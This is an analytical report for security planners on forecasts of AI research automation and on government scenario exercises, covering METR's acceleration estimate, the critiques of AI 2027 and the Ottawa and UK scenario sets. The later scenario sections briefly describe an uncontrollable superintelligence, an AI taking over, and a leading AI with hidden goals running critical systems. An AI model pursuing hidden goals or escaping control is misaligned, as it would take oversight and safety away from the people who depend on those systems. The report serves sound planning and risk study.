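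Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This acceleration depends on the measure used. Sherburn found no break in the trend when comparing the final results that models reached instead of the computing power they needed.

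METR's simpler model treats coding and research as one kind of work, without research taste as a separate skill. It predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. Its author sees it as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast takeoff would be afterwards.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its preferred method for forecasting the Automated Coder. The new method is based on coding uplift rather than the length of tasks AI can complete. Coding uplift is how much faster engineers at leading AI companies write software with AI than without it, and an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

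The authors assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the part that comes from AI. When uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.2, total output grows by only 9%, but AI's contribution doubles. The formula is:

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028.

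This method is much less sensitive to the choice of target. The full AI Futures Model has an uplift of 32 at the milestone in its median case, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The date depends more on the estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030 if present uplift is 1.04 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

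The low figure comes from an experiment in which METR randomly chose which tasks developers could do with AI. METR (2026) no longer trusts the result. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed those tasks up. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The true uplift was therefore probably higher.

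The high figure comes from employees' reports about themselves. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 in Anthropic's September 2025 survey to 4 in its April 2026 survey, which implies a doubling time of two months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Correcting for the unusual strength of the newer model, Mythos Preview, raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

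Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they always do so to the same degree, the growth rate could still be about right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called for a third party to interview employees, ideally ones who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means.

A broader survey by METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI had raised the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If value is a fair stand-in for speed, the first two answers imply that the gain above 1 doubled in about seven months, and the forecast implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Uplift would reach 20 in the summer of 2028 at the first rate and in 2033 at the second. The respondents seem to expect the trend to slow down, while the AI Futures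 Project expects it to continue. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew from earlier studies that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

Two other methods avoid asking people how productive they feel. METR (2026) started from a figure of an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic. If coding used to take half a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a productivity uplift of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8 times. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so the estimate is too high if AI writes more verbose code.

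METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. But METR could directly measure how uplift grows by repeating the same task with a new model every few months.

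The AI Futures Project combines three methods, based on uplift, time horizon and revenue, and gives uplift the most weight. For the revenue method, the group estimates how much the leading AI company would be earning when it reached the milestone. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

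Each forecaster then adjusted the combined result for things the model leaves out. Lifland, for example, allowed for unknown errors and for shortages of training data. As Lifland and colleagues reported, their August forecasts for the Automated Coder were still far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
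| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three agree fairly well on the earliest plausible date and hardly at all on the latest.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

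The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, scores had been rising by about 15 points a year and have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025. That is a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. In the first case, part of the acceleration would not be real.

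METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Planners therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

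From these findings, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. By their reckoning, this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

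### Why 1.7 times the progress takes more than 1.7 times the productivity

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the productivity of Anthropic's staff must have risen by far more than the 70% a planner might infer from this figure. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI researchers mostly speed up software progress, which accounts for about half of AI progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software progress has to be 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, because half of 2.4 plus half of 1 is 1.7.

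Suppose also that research labour and chips for experiments matter equally to software progress, so that doubling only the labour multiplies software progress by the square root of two. To get 2.4 times the software progress from labour alone, a company needs 2.4 squared, or nearly six, times as much labour. In Cotra's version of this calculation, doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much labour.

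The same steps also work in reverse. If AI made every researcher 1.7 times as productive, software progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

The necessary uplift also grows with time, because researchers who move faster use up the easy discoveries sooner and then need more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra allows for this and estimates an uplift of perhaps 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. An uplift of 10 increases output more than hiring ten times the staff would, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

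Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the supply of chips may not have stayed the same. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In the example above, doubling that computing power beyond its normal growth would cut the labour needed from nearly six times to nearly three times. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half with slightly different weights for labour and chips.

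METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the change, but Tadepalli's point is about the chips used for experiments. It is a strong objection to the 1.7 figure, and outsiders can't settle it while Anthropic keeps the relevant data secret.

### From 1.7 to a date in 2027

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings and several other trends to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. They tried five simple methods and then returned to the AI Futures Model.

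| Method | What it assumes or extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of improvement continues without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra point on the index brings a larger gain than the last | July or December 2027 |
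| Davidson's toy model | AI research speeds itself up even without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match the 1.7 estimate count | February 2027 |

Some methods have two dates in the table because the result depends on a further choice. Research taste gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. Uplift per ECI point gives December if we assume the staff's reports are accurate, and July if we assume AI was barely automating research a year earlier, so that the whole speed-up happened within twelve months.

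The research-taste method is fairly easy to reproduce in outline. The AI Futures Model measures taste in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people in a group differ. By one account of the model, AI gains three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, or six a year at double that pace. The best researcher in a thousand is about three standard deviations above the median. At the doubled pace, an AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would therefore match the best in a thousand about six months later. The published estimate is later because it usually starts from a lower level of taste.

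The automation method uses a chart from Anthropic that shows how much of its research AI carries out with varying amounts of human help. Benjamin Todd extended the chart, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his forecast that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The method assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which is rarely true of automation elsewhere.

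The filtered model gives the earliest date. It uses only those runs of the existing simulation in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. Their median is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moves the date later.

Filtering is a standard way to update a model, but here it keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model. The paper examines why its model was so far off but reaches no firm conclusion. Until there is an explanation, the February date deserves less weight than its precision suggests. The other methods do not provide fully independent support, because most of them draw on data from a single company.

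The authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. METR's report was the largest single influence on both forecasts.

Others accept that AI research is accelerating but do not go this far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against plans that fail if things take longer. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who built the toy model in the table, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of chips for experiments has not stopped the speed-up so far, but it could later.

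The step to Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the least certain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. A lack of real-world experience, the problem Second Thoughts raised, could still hold AI back in other fields, which METR's findings don't cover.

*AI Takeoff* (2026), published under the name ronbodkin, modifies the AI Futures Project's calculation by separating two kinds of research judgement: whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale, and whether a better test score means a more useful AI. Nobody has yet measured how fast AI improves at the second kind. If it improves equally fast at both, the model gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, because such judgements are hard to check, the date becomes February 2029.

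In August, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody deliberately slowing it. Its forecasters had not previously agreed on whether to account for government intervention, so the older dates are not strictly comparable with the newer ones.

If a forecast assumes no slowdown, a planner has to account for the possibility of one to estimate the actual chance of an event. Suppose there is a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 without a slowdown, and the planner thinks there is a 30% chance that companies or governments will slow development enough to push it past that date. The overall chance is then 35% (70% of 50%). The 30% estimate is a political judgement, which a security ministry may be better placed to make than an AI forecaster.

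## Testing the date: objections, revisions and the record so far

The most detailed criticism of the dates in *AI 2027* comes from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. Titotal first planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to respond as it kept spreading and a video about it drew millions of views. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, examines only the forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive. The scenario was not derived from that forecast, but the forecast probably led many readers to trust it.

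### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the original model's two versions extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could do a superhuman coder's work. Lifland thought this required AI to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six-week tasks would be enough. Both gave exponential growth a probability of roughly 40%, and gave about the same to a faster curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

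With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second curve fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting length. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. An AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks can't do anything useful, so the mid-2026 date must come from the choice of curve.

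Past data couldn't settle that choice. METR's study had 11 data points, and titotal found two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that fit them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. In a wider set of six curves, each with its own argument for which points to trust, forecasts for the superhuman coder's arrival ranged from mid-2026 to never, and the fastest curve has already proved wrong.

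The model was also inaccurate about the recent past. It assumed that AI was already speeding up research, and titotal ran this part backwards and found it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. This seems a worse fault than a debatable curve, because the forecasters could have found it with information they already had.

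Their preferred version started with RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research tasks. In the write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores and gave an 80% chance that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves, and Jurkovic's most likely date was in 2025. The critic at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought the write-up misleading.

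### What the forecasters conceded and changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and replied below the critique. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not show a typical run of their model. They also dropped one of their arguments that growth was accelerating. They had counted it as a sign of acceleration that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, but the shorter delay makes progress look faster than it is.

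They kept the accelerating curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. But titotal replied that the curve eventually takes AI from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. The model counts AI's help with research separately, so it's hard to see what would cause such a jump. The objection is a good one for the far end of the curve, but weaker for the stretch before Jurkovic's six weeks.

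Lifland calculated that someone who rejected the accelerating curve but accepted his other choices would still estimate a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. A planner might well act on a 10% chance, so the curve matters less for security planning than the long debate about it suggests.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a forecast should rest on judgement. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objected that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The objection is fair, since nobody has data on a technology that doesn't exist yet. But Lifland accepted that the number of freely chosen settings was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared readers outside his circle would think the model useless, and admitted this might be motivated reasoning. Planners should therefore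 ask forecasters which inputs were measured and which were guessed.

The replacement model of December 2025 fixed several of these problems. With Lifland's settings, and accelerating growth in both versions, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five added years to a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before coding is automated. Revised settings, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for chips to run experiments each added about a year. Only 0.6 years came from AI's 80% time horizon growing more slowly than expected. The forecasters had mostly been correcting their own work, though newspaper readers could easily have taken the later dates as news that AI had slowed down.

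### Slow adoption

Someone can accept that AI will improve quickly and still expect the world to change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to reorganise production around electric motors. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also need evidence that a product is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

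In November 2025 they and several *AI 2027* authors published a list of points of agreement. Both sides expected AI to remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, and agreed that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon that might happen.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. AI assistants that order food or book travel struggled to find users in 2025, as *AI 2027* had predicted. Coding agents spread much faster. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Programmers can check much of an agent's work by running it, and they rarely need a regulator's permission to use one.

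Slow adoption would delay the scenario's robot factories, which require land, machinery and many cooperating firms, but it does little to stop a state from stealing a model or using one to attack networks. An AI company can also adopt its own product immediately. Defence ministries tend to adopt slowly, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a ministry may face AI-run attacks years before its own forces benefit much from AI.

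### How the scenario has scored

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. Overall, they put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered this a worse measure.

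Progress was among the slowest on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

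The mistaken graph affected how the time-horizon forecast would be graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace in the graph they had shared, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model that matched the story's dates. An honest grader could therefore have judged the forecast a failure or a success from the same measurements, depending on which curve the public had seen. Even the 104% figure is weak support for the model, because its curve climbs steeply only later and looks similar to much slower curves for the first year or so.

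In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data put the pace nearer 75%, which would mean late 2028. Both dates assume that reality stays behind the story by the same proportion. In February the forecasters expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

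In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. By then they had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the test scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench had been one of the slow results, so the removal may account for part of the apparent improvement.

The predictions most relevant to security planners were less accurate. In the story, China concentrates its AI companies and computing power under state direction in mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this, though they noted that they were not China experts. By that point in the story, the leading American company is also secure against major criminal groups and disgruntled employees. They judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that level, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents, though their model weights might be better protected. The largest error was about public attention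 to AI, which had not risen in the survey that Lifland and colleagues had chosen to measure it.

In November, the forecasters reported that reality was five months ahead of the scenario, but only in AI's effect on the pace of progress. In August, AI's uplift to research had been far behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025. Three months later, a closely related quantity was ahead of schedule. Most of that change probably reflects METR's new assessment, since little that happened in between could explain it. The quantity is so hard to measure that errors in the estimate may be as large as the gap between the scenario and reality.

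### How the forecasts have moved

The forecasters have changed which milestones they forecast as well as the dates, so the table compares only forecasts of the same milestone. Dates are medians. "AGI" here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone the AI Futures Project converts its older AGI forecasts to.

| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
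| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier than in January | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some of the older dates may not assume this, so the last step is less certain than the others. The table omits the November forecasts because they concern the Superhuman AI Researcher or give a range of probabilities for AGI instead of a median.

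Over a longer period, however, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI dates much earlier as AI improved, which suggests that their original dates were too late. According to the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 when he joined OpenAI in 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Since 2022, Kokotajlo's median has moved a few years later and then most of the way back, so anyone who had rewritten a ten-year programme after each change would have wasted a lot of work.

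The November revision followed a clear failure of the model. In August, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of the 1.7-fold acceleration inferred in November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues reported this themselves, and it is among the most useful information they have given planners.

Events with a 4% chance do happen, but when one does, it should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose a planner was 80% confident in the model and 20% confident in a rival that gave the same event a 40% chance. If the acceleration is real, the planner's confidence in the first model should fall to about 29%. Rebuilding the model to allow for harder discoveries was sound in principle, but METR's evidence suggests that the revision may have reduced the expected early help from AI too much.

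The 1.7 figure could also be wrong. If we used METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and kept the 80% share for AI, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.3 times, and the surprise would be much smaller.

Mowshowitz thought many people were only catching up in November. Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported that their work was speeding up, so he saw little reason to wait for METR to confirm it. But AI companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, so planners are right to give an outside assessment more weight than the companies' own statements.

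### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Outsiders could only partly check METR's assessment. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether it mattered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. So even readers with full access might not have agreed on a figure.

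The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The lack of payment reduces one conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's consent for this kind of access, and anyone who wants to repeat the work will need it too.

An earlier case shows how much a public version can leave out. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the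 true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

The numerical difference is tiny, but the public wording made a close judgment sound settled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Governments may be able to see private versions of such reports, and planners with that access shouldn't rely on the public ones.

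### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasts from other groups depend heavily on who was asked and how. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, described by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for all occupations to become fully automatable. The two milestones are close in meaning, but the dates are 69 years apart. Respondents also gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability by a certain year or the year that matched a certain probability.

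By late 2025, an average of forecasting websites gave even odds of AGI by 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about 2027 and 2028. The companies have products to sell and investors to persuade. Academics may have thought less about the question, and their answers are from 2023, before most of the progress described above, so a planner shouldn't treat them as a current expert view.

A few old forecasts have held up surprisingly well. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it even odds by 2028. Both relied on growth in computing power. But the roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. People remember the forecasters who still look right, which makes the method seem better than it was.

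Specialists in AI timelines are also self-selected, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career forecasting it. In 2021, Lifland discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety for roughly this reason. By mid-2024 his own median had moved to 2035, which he thinks was at least partly because he had been spending time around people who expected AGI soon. He probably both learned from them and absorbed the views of a small group. Agreement among forecasters who read and advise one another is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

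The METR report also affected people outside the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz reports that the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. These people follow the field closely, but they were all responding to much of the same evidence, so a planner shouldn't count their views as separate confirmations.

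One way to broaden the group is to recruit a fixed panel of people with different backgrounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier questions. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters generally thought serious harm was likely, though they may have been less alarmed about extinction than many AI safety researchers.

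Experts in this survey forecast consequences instead of arrival dates. For example, they expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. A police force can conclude that it needs more capacity in either case, and debate the date only when deciding how much to add.

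### Planning with a forecast that keeps moving

A planner can reasonably combine forecasts instead of choosing the best one. In an invented example, one forecast gives AI a 50% chance of outperforming top experts before 2028 and a 90% chance before 2032. A second gives 10% and 50%, and a third gives 1% and 15%. With equal weights, the combined chance is about 20% before 2028 and 52% before 2032.

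Suppose the planner then reads a new report and decides to give the first view half the weight and the others a quarter each. The combined chances rise to about 28% and 61%. That may justify starting some measures sooner, but if the planner had switched entirely from the second view to the first, the first figure would have jumped from 10% to 50%. The weights are a matter of judgement, but writing them down lets colleagues challenge them.

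The evidence up to November 2026 supports giving substantial weight to arrival within a year or two, but not removing the 2030s from the plan. Protection for systems already in use therefore has to be worth having in 2027, and a building or weapon due in 2035 has to remain useful even if AI changes much less than the forecasters expect.

The AI Futures Project aims to publish updates every quarter, and a ministry could review its own estimate about as often, with an extra review after something like METR's report. Each review should record why the estimate moved. New measurements of AI are a reason to reconsider the security plan. A corrected formula may also be a reason, but the planner should first check whether the correction has caused an error in the other direction. If only the milestone or the assumption about government action has changed, the old and new dates are estimates of different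 things, and the plan may not need to change.

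## Choosing a set of futures instead of planning on one

Even if security planners knew that AI would overtake human experts in 2029, the danger would still depend on how many companies had such a system, whether they could control it, and how many hospitals and power stations already relied on it. Planners therefore write several scenarios that differ in more than timing, and look for measures that would be worth having in most of them.

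### How planners build a set

Planners list the factors that could shape the future and pick out those that are both important and uncertain. Factors that are important but nearly certain go into every scenario, as the growing demand for oil did at Shell. Planners then choose two or more possible outcomes for each uncertainty and combine them. Even five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 futures, too many for a minister to read about.

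The British government's science advisers started with those 32 combinations in 2023, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). They checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, such as AI that can't do office work replacing most office workers. Experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they considered most varied and informative.

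A set of scenarios is useful only if it puts some strain on current plans. If a ministry's plans work in all five of its scenarios, the plans may be excellent, but more probably the ministry chose easy scenarios. However, if planners choose scenarios for the strain they cause, the number of scenarios in which something happens doesn't indicate how likely it is. For example, superintelligence may appear in three out of five scenarios without being 60% likely.

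### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, shortly before *AI 2027* appeared, about 30 intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day of scenario work. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) had already warned that leaps in AI capability could lead to "moments of strategic surprise".

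Participants received the scenarios beforehand in a background paper. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe how three variables produced them. One was how capable AI would be by 2030, with five possible trajectories:

- Stall: AI is barely more capable than today.
- Plateau: AI improves a good deal, then gets stuck on a few abilities it would need to match people at everything.
- Fast: AI keeps improving rapidly and is heading for AGI, but has not reached it.
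- Accelerating: AI helps to automate its own development and reaches AGI.
- Exponential: many AGIs working in parallel bring about superintelligence.

The other variables were whether people could reliably control the AI and how many leading developers there were (one, two or many). Together with the five trajectories, these give 30 combinations.

To reduce these to five, Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme futures, because governments tend to neglect them. They treated "plateau" and "fast" as one case, since nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last. They skipped AGI because they expected a company with one AGI to run many copies and soon reach superintelligence. They included superintelligence that people can control, although they think it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

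| Scenario for 2030 | Main security risks | Suggested responses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: AI is little better than in 2026, but more reliable and in use everywhere | AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks, cheap autonomous weapons | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences, agree rules on autonomous weapons |
| Precarious Precipice: AI beats people at many tasks and is one breakthrough short of AGI | Arms races, accidents in critical systems, people gradually losing their say in decisions | Limit adoption jointly with other countries if necessary, watch research for a sudden jump |
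| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable superintelligences | War between their owners, perhaps through miscalculation | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Tyranny by whoever controls it | Build checks and balances into companies and governments, consider international control |
| Rogue ASI: superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction or permanent loss of power | Prevent anyone from building it, prepare to isolate or destroy data centres |

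The decision to skip AGI is debatable because it assumes a fast takeoff, one of the least certain steps in *AI 2027*. If takeoff lasted several years, armed forces would have human-level AI throughout, and no scenario in the set describes that period. The set also has no scenario devoted to weaker AI that escapes control.

One group of participants discussed AI Stall and concluded that adopting AI would transform national security even if the technology hardly improved. Another group imagined an American superintelligence and named nuclear war as "the first and main risk", because a rival might attack before the gap in power grew too wide. Its members added that a rival might attack even if the superintelligence did not exist, as long as the rival believed it did.

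The group that imagined China having the superintelligence found no benefits, and one view was that this was "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Some members were less worried about an American superintelligence, since the United States is Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to stay on good terms with Washington. That is more a wish than a plan, which shows why the exercise was worthwhile. Canadian security planning relies on the alliance, and the exercise made officials consider what they would do without it.

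The rogue superintelligence group expected events to move faster than governments could decide. They considered desperate measures such as destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, but recognised that these would cause mass starvation. Their first priority was prevention through international agreements. One participant compared preparing for rogue AI to building wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams.

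Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly advise governments to start preparing now for a company or state to develop AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also recommend international cooperation against most of the risks, which is unsurprising because CIGI set up the programme behind the workshop to promote international governance of AI. The case for preparing does not depend on cooperation, since a country that expects none needs its own defences even more.

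### How other official sets treat early arrival

The British Government Office for Science's June 2026 scenarios cover six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The Office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. It assumes no new British policy in any scenario, so that departments can use the scenarios to test their own policies.

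In its fastest scenario, "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, and China has nationalised its AI sector. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access to the best American systems several months after the US government. The leading AI has acquired hidden goals and already runs critical systems.

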